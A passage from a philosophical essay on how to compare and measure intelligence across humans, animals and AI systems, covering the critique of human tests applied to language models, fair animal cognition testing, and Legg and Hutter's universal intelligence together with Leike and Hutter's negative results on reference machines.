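*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*₄ − *b*₄)²]

By this measure the person is 97 points from the crow and 102 from the language model, so the crow is slightly more like us. If the testers count only chess and written questions, the language model is 28 points from the person and the crow is 76. The formula also treats ten points of chess as equal to ten points of tool-making. Ranking by the partial order doesn't require this assumption, because it only compares scores on the same task.

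The claim that the space of minds is wide is about how far apart minds are, and nobody has supplied the dimensions and scales that would make it exact. A looser version of premise 3 is still hard to doubt, because a crow and a chess engine differ enormously on any reasonable choice of scales, and no single ranking captures how they differ.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use similar reasoning against the linear model, their name for the common view that AI progresses from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They first argue that "human level" is a poor reference point. It shifts over time, as when people stopped treating chess as a high point of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is also vague, and hard to justify, since apes presumably have general intelligence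 too but nobody uses them as the standard.

Their deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be one thing. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort or weigh them. People do badly in most environments, including the deep sea and the middle of a star, and cannot sense electric fields in water as some animals can. Somebody could build a model that scored a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave a very different score.

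Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to describe an intelligence as familiar or strange, depending on how closely it resembles ours in its behaviour or its mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. An absurd mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score is weak evidence of broad abilities.

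Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main case is the adversarial example, a picture that an image-recognition program gets wrong after a change too small for people to see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and others, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't count against human intelligence.

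The comparison with illusions is fair, though it could excuse too many errors. Someone who falls for an illusion can still see well, but someone who mistakes one object for another all day has poor sight, even if the mistakes are consistent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such errors do not settle the matter on their own, so how often a system makes them, and on how many kinds of task, is still evidence.

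The lack of a single scale for intelligence does not justify doubts about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Without the word "virtually", that describes a system that ranks above people in the partial order, which requires no weighting of domains. For the same reason, Kelly is wrong to call "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue, separately, that machines will probably keep some weaknesses for as long as their architecture differs from ours. That is a forecast, and it could be wrong even if intelligence has many dimensions.

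Their practical warning, which comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, is more convincing. She calls language models "savant" systems because they far exceed people at some things and struggle with others. She argues that people may be caught off guard if they expect machines to become just like us before surpassing us. Her warning would hold even if there were a single scale of intelligence, because a machine could match a human's total score with a very different mix of individual scores.

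### One capacity or many

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to the creature and surroundings in which it developed, so that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. Many researchers fall between the two. One might believe in a single underlying capacity, for example, but test each domain separately because no universal test works yet.

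Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants show. On featureless ground, an ant gets home by tracking how far it has gone and in which directions. In a forest full of obstacles, following landmarks would work far better. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is a description people impose on the ant.

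This example gives the realists some evidence, since flies and artificial networks arrived at the same ring circuit for tracking direction. That would be a strange coincidence if the problem existed only in our descriptions. But one shared solution to one problem falls far short of showing that a single capacity underlies all thinking.

Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If being intelligent means having a way of thinking that works where one lives, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. They suggest that pluralists should instead compare systems on other properties, such as efficiency or danger to others. But anyone who calls one machine more dangerous than another accepts that some comparisons across systems make sense. The partial order is a reasonable middle position, since it allows comparisons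 on any stated task without assuming that a single capacity lies behind them all.

Language models have improved steadily at many kinds of task as developers have made them larger. Realists interpret this as growth in a general capacity. Pluralists think developers are getting better at building models that pass tests designed by people, and that the models may pass them by doing something quite unlike what people do.

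### Correlated abilities

A single number may summarise many dimensions without losing much if abilities rise and fall together, as they do in people. In Spearman's data, marks in mathematics accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in English marks (the square of their correlation, 0.64). Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that people have several fairly separate kinds of ability, but his view is hard to reconcile with figures like these. Their point that such correlations come from only one species is stronger.

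If larger language models do better on most tests, their scores will correlate, and an average will fairly summarize how each model compares with the others. This would not require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson's explanation of *g* may apply, since a larger network trained on more text has more of whatever each test draws on.

But a number that works within each group need not work between them. People's scores might form a long, thin cloud in the space, and language models' scores another in a different direction. Each group would then be ranked well by a different number, and anybody comparing a person with a model would have to choose between the two. The chess engine would lie in neither cloud. The realists would be supported only if abilities correlated across people, crows, engines and language models together. Chess engines alone make that unlikely, because they score highest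 at one task and can't do most others.

### Which minds people build

Training on human writing may bring machines closer to human minds. Ball wrote in 2022 that common sense would not appear in AI just because its circuits got bigger, and that engineers would have to put it in by hand. Language models have since acquired a good deal of it from text, and the best now answer nearly all of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try.

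Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless call AI the strangest intelligence we have met. They rank it as stranger than the octopus, which has to find food and a mate as we do. But people can talk with a language model and not with an octopus. By their own account, familiarity depends on many things, from hardware and speed to learned habits, and their argument against a neutral scale of intelligence applies equally to strangeness. In their terms, a language model is probably familiar outwardly and strange inwardly. Outward likeness matters most for conversation, but inward likeness matters more for predicting where the system will fail.

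We also can't infer from the size of the space which minds people will make. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but libraries are full of readable books because authors want readers. AI companies want machines that can talk to people and do paid work, and they have a vast supply of human writing to train them on. Because their customers are human, these companies have a commercial reason to aim for human-like general intelligence, which Ball calls an arbitrary target because our place in the space is not special. Kelly could still be right that many machines will have their own narrow purposes. Yampolskiy's questions for a future science of minds include how minds are distributed in the space and whether some regions attract designs.

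Premise 4 therefore does not follow from premise 3 alone. If developers built only machines whose abilities were correlated as people's are, a human scale would suit those machines well, even if many other kinds of mind were possible. The better reason to assess today's machines as their own points in the space of possible minds is that their test scores are uneven in ways that people's seldom are.

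Assessing them this way still requires people to choose the dimensions. In *Philip Ball*, a review of Ball's book for The Arts Desk, Jon Turney doubts how far the exercise can go when the only kind of mind we know well is trying to describe itself and all the others. Yampolskiy argues more formally that because a human mind has a finite number of states, there must be minds with too many states for any human to understand fully. This is less worrying than it sounds, because people understand how a memory chip works without going through everything it could store. The more immediate difficulty is that people tend to name abilities they have or have seen in animals. A machine that was very good at something nobody had thought of would get no credit for it, and its testers might mistake the behaviour for a fault.

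## Fair tests of minds unlike our own

Testers can also miss an ability they know well because their test suits only one kind of body or mind. Elephants have large brains and complex social lives, but for years they did badly on tests of insight, which means solving a problem suddenly, without trial and error. Chimpanzees had passed such tests by using sticks and boxes to get bananas hung out of reach. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, hung fruit above three elephants at a zoo in Washington and left bamboo sticks nearby. None of the elephants reached for the fruit with a stick, though they readily used sticks to scratch themselves.

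The researchers had also left objects strong enough to stand on. In his seventh session Kandula, a seven-year-old male, rolled a plastic cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up with his trunk. The next day he did this repeatedly. Later he fetched the cube from a hiding place, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tyre.

Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem. An elephant smells and feels with the tip of its trunk, which curls back when the trunk holds a stick. An elephant holding a stick therefore can't use the tip to find food, whereas a chimpanzee holding one loses nothing comparable. This doesn't explain why the two females failed, since they had a tub to stand on and never moved it in 28 sessions. But Kandula's success shows that the stick test could miss an ability that an elephant had.

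### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a test. Competence, as *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines it, is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite having it. Researchers who study animals have long had to tell these cases apart without being able to ask the subject what went wrong.

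In *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) set out three conditions for a fair test. The animal must be able to perceive the materials, have the motor skill to handle them, and want to take part. Most male marmosets, for example, cannot tell red from green, so some researchers use yellow and blue objects. Chimpanzees do better at getting food out of a box with traps in it when they can use a finger instead of a tool.

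Motivation is harder to control. In one common test of whether animals understand what others see, a helpful person indicates where food is hidden. According to *Gaze following*, several researchers think chimpanzees do badly at this because they compete for food and would rarely tell one another where it is. Hare and others therefore let a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee into a room with two pieces of food, one of which the high-ranking animal could not see. According to *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, the low-ranking chimpanzees went for the piece their rival could not see.

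A better test can also weaken the evidence that an animal has an ability. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees competed for two food sticks of equal length, one of which looked longer from the competitor's side. They avoided that stick more often when the competitor had already chosen, as if they knew about the competitor's mistake. But the same stick looked more attractive to them, so they might simply have assumed that the competitor shared their preference. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove that preference, the effect disappeared.

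Adapting a test can change what it measures. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watches whether the animal uses the mirror to examine it. National Geographic's *Elephants recognise themselves in mirror* explains that some animals might fail without lacking self-awareness, because gorillas may treat a direct stare as aggression and dogs rely on smell more than sight. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, designed a test without a mirror. An elephant stood on a mat and had to hand over a stick tied to the mat, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off significantly more often in this test than when they had no need to.

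Knowing that one's body is in the way may not be the same ability as recognising one's reflection, so the new test can't simply replace the old one. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the general dilemma that an identical test may favour one species, while tests adapted to each species may no longer be comparable. Researchers have to show in each case that a change removed an obstacle and that the test still measures the same ability.

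### Two errors and their opposite

Tests of language models can go wrong in the same ways. Anthropocentric bias means applying human standards to something non-human without good reason, and Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of it. One, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. In one of their examples, people and language models were compared on sentences with clauses inside clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no help. When another researcher put a few solved examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

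It can be hard to tell which factors are separate from the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had published the original result, replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without running a program.

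This reply could excuse too much. If every skill that a model lacks counts as an outside factor, no failure can be evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. A pupil who gets the answers with a calculator has not shown that she can do long division. But researchers can test whether counting explains a model's failure by giving it help with counting alone. If it still fails the puzzles, counting was not the whole problem.

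The other error, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. Suppose one network has memorised a huge table of sums, and another has learned a general procedure for addition that no person uses. Testing both on new sums would show that only the second can add, because the first fails on any sum outside its table. The second network's method would count against it only if the question were whether it is human-like.

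The opposite mistake, anthropomorphic bias, is to credit a machine with human qualities, whether strengths or weaknesses, without good reason. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) started from the hypothesis that language models, like people, have a limited working memory, the capacity to hold and use information during a task. In its *n*-back test, a subject sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Scores fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and the researchers inferred a limit of about three items, much like a person's.

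In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) checked whether the models had understood the test. They asked eight models to name the earlier letter, so that each mistake would show which task the model was doing. When the instructions asked for the letter two steps back, the weakest models kept naming the letter one step back. Even with feedback, one of them could not give two correct answers in a row in ten practice rounds of four letters each, which a shortage of memory would hardly explain. GPT-3.5, the model in the earlier study, tended to start with the correct task and drift towards an easier one as its mistakes accumulated.

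The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter from ten steps back 57 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent after seeing worked examples that began with easier versions. Hu and Lewis conclude only that misunderstanding explains part of the low scores, so some of the models may also have a memory limit, which the original test could not distinguish from misunderstanding.

### A memory test without any memory

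A digit-span test misleads in the other direction, by making a machine look extraordinary. An examiner briefly presents a list of digits, and the person repeats it. People manage about seven digits on average, or five when repeating them backwards. The list is gone by the time they answer, so they have to rely on memory, and the score measures a limit on human memory.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six language models, with lists of 7, 15, 20, 30 and 50 digits. The models repeated lists of every length almost perfectly. On a human scale, a span of 50 would be prodigious.

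But a language model still has the list while it answers. It writes its answer one piece at a time, and at each step it can draw on its whole input, which contains the list and whatever it has written so far. If the list starts 4, 1, 9, it copies the 4, then finds and copies the digit after the 4, and so on to the end. A person could do just as well by reading 50 digits aloud from a card, but that wouldn't show that they had a memory span of 50.

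The score shows that the models can copy 50 digits accurately. It does not measure how much they can hold in mind, because the task never required them to hold anything. It also does not show how long a list would have to be before they failed.

Repeating the digits backwards was harder, and most models managed between 11 and 20. De Langis and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models' working memory is much weaker than their short-term memory. This interpretation has the same flaw, since the digits are still in the input while the model reverses them. The models probably lost their place while moving backwards through the list. De Langis and colleagues themselves call comparing models' memory with people's "inherently flawed".

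Making the conditions equal would not fix the test. If people could keep the card, they would get full marks too. If testers deleted the list from the model's input before it answered, the model would have nothing to work from unless it had made notes, and then the test would measure its notes. A more useful question is what limits a language model, such as how much text it can take in at once and how reliably it finds one item in a long input.

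### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) take a much broader view in *Position*, calling in the subtitle for researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

The argument's first premise, that a psychological test is a measuring instrument and not just a set of questions, is hard to dispute. A test's makers try the questions on a sample of a population, such as English-speaking adults, and revise them until the answers fit a theory of the trait they want to measure. An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar point about exams. Exam setters throw out questions that don't separate strong candidates from weak ones, so an exam's validity is a finding about people.

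Sühr and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't belong to the population used to calibrate the test. The questions may work differently for a model, or a trait such as anxiety may not exist in it.

The next premise is that scores from two groups are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance. This requires that members of both groups with the same level of the trait give the same spread of answers:

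*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *F* is the distribution of the answers *X*, *ξ* is the level of the trait and *g* is the group. If equally outgoing Germans and Brazilians gave different answers to a question about parties, the question would not be invariant, and a difference between the two groups' scores might have nothing to do with how outgoing they were.

Finally, Sühr and colleagues offer evidence that a personality test fails this requirement. One of its questions asks whether the person is inventive, as a sign of open-mindedness. The question's loading, which measures how strongly the answers reflect the trait, was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 took the whole test a hundred times. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness explains, which is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4.

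The experiment is weaker than the argument around it. The human figure reflects differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 figure reflects differences between runs of one model. A low loading from one person taking the test a hundred times would not show that the person had no personality. Eighteen questions also dropped out because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that other ways of varying the answers did not produce invariance either. The experiment also tested personality rather than ability, so it does not establish that an arithmetic test would fail in the same way.

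A model can match people's average scores on a personality test without having a personality, though some researchers have taken such a match as a sign of human-like personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, people tend to average near the middle. Many personality questions are worded in reverse, so that agreeing lowers the score. A model that answered 4 to everything would score 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones, and with equal numbers of each it would average exactly 3.

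These premises support a narrower conclusion than the subtitle's. They show that nobody should read a machine's score as a measure of a human trait until someone has checked that the test works on machines. Sühr and colleagues direct much of their criticism at tests used "without empirical validation", and they accept that comparing models with people can tell us something about what models can do.

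### An intelligence test for eight models

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, gave language models a human intelligence battery. He used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI. He marked each answer in two ways. Exact matching accepted only answers identical to the expected one, while an AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the models) decided whether the answer contained the right idea.

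| Ability | Exact match | AI judge | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 42% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Knowledge | 100% | 37% | undefined |
| Quantitative reasoning | 26% | 71% | 0.36 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 50% | 0.33 |

The models' IQ scores ranged from 85.0 to 121.4. Over all 1,800 answers, marks by exact match and marks by the judge had a correlation of only 0.175. On the knowledge questions, every model got full marks by exact match, while the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. Reddy concludes that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

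Reddy's results suggest faulty marking instead. He argues that models give long answers, which fail an exact match even when they are right. For example, a model that names Paris in a full sentence gets no mark by exact match and full marks from the judge. In the knowledge results, however, exact match gave higher scores than the judge. An answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge should have passed all of those answers too. At least one of the two methods was not working, and the judge's printed instructions give a mark of 1.0 to incorrect answers as well as correct ones.

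The IQ scores are no more reliable. One formula gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 121.4 and another gave it 80.7. GPT-5 got 100, although the judge marked it above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities. Reddy also lists nine models, but one appears twice.

He calls the perfect knowledge scores statistically impossible, with a probability of about one in 10¹²⁰. That figure assumes the models were guessing, each with an even chance of being right. If the questions were as easy as the one about Paris, eight perfect scores would not be surprising. The overall correlation is also low partly because the knowledge questions are pooled with the others. The study is therefore poor evidence that human tests cannot work on machines, though it illustrates well how much a score can depend on the marking.

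### Validating a human test for a machine

Tests designed for humans can still be informative about a machine if researchers validate them for that machine. Millière and Rathkopf defend starting from human abilities, provided researchers treat them as a guide to what to look for and not as a definition of what counts as thinking. Researchers may then revise the list of abilities based on what they find.

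A validation begins with a claim that could turn out false, such as "models that score higher on this test will make fewer mistakes in planning deliveries." "This model is good at reasoning" is too vague. The next step is to make sure that the model can take the test. Hu and Lewis's method, which applies widely, is to have the model show which task it is doing and then check whether its mistakes fit some other task. The model should also get instructions and practice comparable to what people get.

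The researchers then change details that should not affect the result. De Langis and colleagues gave each task in 30 versions, with different wording and layout. When one of two small models beat the other by at least ten percentage points on one version, there was a 16 per cent chance that another version would reverse the result by at least as much. Testing with only one version could therefore have favoured the wrong model. Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that most studies report only accuracy, without asking a model the same question twice or checking whether it found the right answer for the wrong reason.

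A fair test needs questions that a program's developers haven't seen. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers who can see an intelligence test can solve its puzzles themselves and write the solution into a program, which then passes because of their intelligence rather than its own. Chollet prefers to borrow the methods of psychological testing rather than the tests themselves.

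The scores must also predict something outside the test. Sühr and colleagues explain that a high correlation with other benchmarks is not enough, because all of them might be measuring how much computing power went into training. Predicting performance on real work would be better evidence. Checking for measurement invariance is harder still, because it requires a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of the same few.

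Machines have advantages as test subjects. A researcher can restart a model for every question, reorder the answers to see whether its choice changes, or train a copy on part of the material. Some questions still take a long time to settle. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and building the case took decades of experiments.

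## Universal intelligence, a formal measure that leaves people out

Validating a human test on machines is slow and has to be repeated for each new kind of machine. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system from the start. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting measure, universal intelligence, gives any system a single number.

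### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. Whatever it interacts with is its environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats without end. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't assume that every system understands instructions. Animal trainers have the same problem and use food instead. A tester can set almost any task by deciding what earns the reward.

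Legg and Hutter's first example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if the guess is correct. The guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action, the number of heads is the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter of the time each, so the best strategy is always to guess 1. If the coins favour heads, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and switch to 2.

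Adding up rewards raises the question of how long to wait for them. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, earns 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936, so the explorer is ahead. Any fixed limit on how far ahead to look would be arbitrary, since looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the exchange lasts. An agent's result in one environment is its expected total reward:

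*V*(*π*, *μ*) = E(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is the environment, the *r*s are the rewards, and E is the average over all chance outcomes.

The Two Coins Game satisfies the cap if a correct guess is worth ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 then has an expected total of 0.5, and one who always guesses 2 has 0.25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing 1 earns 0.18 and always guessing 2 earns 0.81. A player who guesses 1 for three rounds and then switches to 2 earns only about 0.26, because the first three rounds carry seven eighths of the available reward. A slower reward schedule would give the player more time to learn, so each environment's schedule determines how much later rewards count.

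No single environment is enough to measure intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved this for agents and environments that involve no chance. An agent can match the reward another agent gets in one environment by taking the same actions in the same order, while ignoring every signal it receives. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes environments with coin tosses, since a program can calculate the probabilities of the tosses without being able to predict them. The environments they leave out mostly have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them. Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the universe may not be computable by saying that no known law of physics is incomputable.

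### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a measure can't give them all the same weight and still have a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Their example is an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four terms, followed by 58. The test's designers count 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

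To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing:

*K*(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x*

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. An environment also has a complexity, because a program can describe it. The reference machine, *U*, is a universal computer, which can run any program written in its own language.

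Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is 2^(−*K*). If someone typed a program by tossing a coin for each bit, this would be the chance of typing that environment's shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter also use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. Universal intelligence is then

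*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum covers every environment *μ* in the class. In words, it is the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up.

A complex environment can be easy. It might have a rich structure that no agent could work out and still give the full reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want to reward agents, on average, for expecting simple explanations.

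The measure ranks some simple agents as most people would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action tends to bring reward after each observation does better. An agent that also remembers the step before does better still, since it can succeed in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". An agent that plans two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, which gives no reward until the ride down, while the others stay at the bottom collecting a small reward for resting. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, ranks below even the simplest of these learners. It does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, but it can't exploit even the most obvious patterns in any other.

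AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, considers at every step all the computable environments it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same quantity that the measure adds up.

Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so people might do badly in complex environments of other kinds. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning programs might even score higher than people. Taking that as proof that the measure is wrong would mean using people as the standard again.

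### Changing the machine

Every complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. To see how much this can matter, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents, X and Y. X does well in A, and Y does well in B and C.

| Environment | X earns | Y earns | Length on the first machine | Weight | Length on the second machine | Weight |
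|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |

On the first machine, X scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525. Y scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.4375, so X is the more intelligent agent. On the second machine, X scores 0.2625 and Y scores 0.70, so the ranking reverses, although both agents behave as before.

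Changing the machine can move the scores only by a limited factor. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. If the interpreters in both directions are at most *c* bits long, no environment's complexity changes by more than *c* bits. Its weight then changes by a factor of at most 2^*c*, and so does every agent's score. Mathematicians call this invariance. In the invented case, no length changes by more than 2 bits, so no score can change by more than a factor of 4. X's score halves and Y's rises by 60 per cent.

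This guarantee is too weak to protect a ranking. Since one agent's score may fall by a factor of 2^*c* while another's rises by the same factor, a ranking is certain to survive only if one score is more than 4^*c* times the other. The ratio has to exceed 16 when *c* = 2, and about 10⁶⁰ with an interpreter of only 100 bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar limit on the weights, which depends only on the two machines and not on the environment. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that the ratio between the probabilities two machines give the same sequence can be anything, depending on the pair.

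Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and found that the order of their example agents wasn't very sensitive to the choice of machine.

### Leike and Hutter's theorems

Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), and they called their results "entirely negative". Their measure discounts later rewards instead of capping the total and admits a slightly wider class of environments, but is otherwise the same. They proved that anyone free to choose the machine can make the best agent look nearly worthless and a useless one look nearly perfect.

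The easiest proof starts with an AIXI built on some ordinary machine. We can design an environment that gives an agent no reward, forever, if its first action is the same as this AIXI's, and full reward, forever, if it is any other. We can then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The machine is still universal, because every other computable environment keeps some weight.

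A subtler construction is the dogmatic prior. A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence, and AIXI's prior comes from its reference machine. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, a rule for acting that a program could follow, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that is indistinguishable from the usual weighted mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the rule. After the first action that breaks the rule, the reward is zero forever, which they call going to hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

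An AIXI with such a prior will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. Suppose it gives the hell environment about 99 per cent of its belief and everything else about 1 per cent. Any action then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum everywhere else, so AIXI does nothing if it expects more than that from doing nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to act to learn that there is no hell.

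If the rule is a terrible one, AIXI with the dogmatic prior will score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. If testers use the dogmatic machine for the measure itself, the agent that follows the rule will score within any chosen margin of the maximum, even though it receives no more reward than before. The scores of agents that break the rule collapse, because nearly the whole test now consists of an environment that punishes them. This works for any computable policy, so there is a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

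There is even a machine on which all agents are equally intelligent, provided that rewards count only for a fixed number of steps. Suppose they count for 100 steps and every action is a yes or a no. Every program on this machine begins with 100 additional bits, and each bit determines whether the machine reverses one of the agent's actions before the environment receives it. For every program that leaves an action alone, there is an equally long one that reverses it, so on average the agent's actions make no difference.

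Ranking agents over all computable environments requires weighting the environments. Without weights, there is only a partial order, in which one agent outranks another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this order never ranks one agent above another. Suppose that agents P and Q behave identically up to some point and then choose differently. One environment leads them both to that point, and from then on gives the full reward to the agent that made P's choice and nothing to the other. Another environment does the reverse. Each agent does better than the other in one of these environments, so neither outranks the other, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing.

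These results concern agents that act. Solomonoff induction, a related method that only predicts the next item in a sequence, is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. It also weights hypotheses by program length, but changing the machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next item whether or not its guess was right, so evidence can eventually correct a bad starting point, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

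*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI can ease the dogmatic prior problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. It would eventually disobey and find out whether hell is real. This doesn't fix the measure, though, because a tester using a dogmatic machine would still give the agent a low score for disobeying.

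### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But no one has defined what makes a machine natural, so we can't exclude these machines by permitting only natural ones.

One idea is to require that an ordinary machine's programs run on the new machine with only a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine meets this requirement. If it gives about a thousandth of its weight to the usual environments, an ordinary program needs only about ten extra bits to run on it. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine is longer because it has to contain the dogma. Requiring both interpreters to be short would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas, but someone would first have to decide which machine was the ordinary one.

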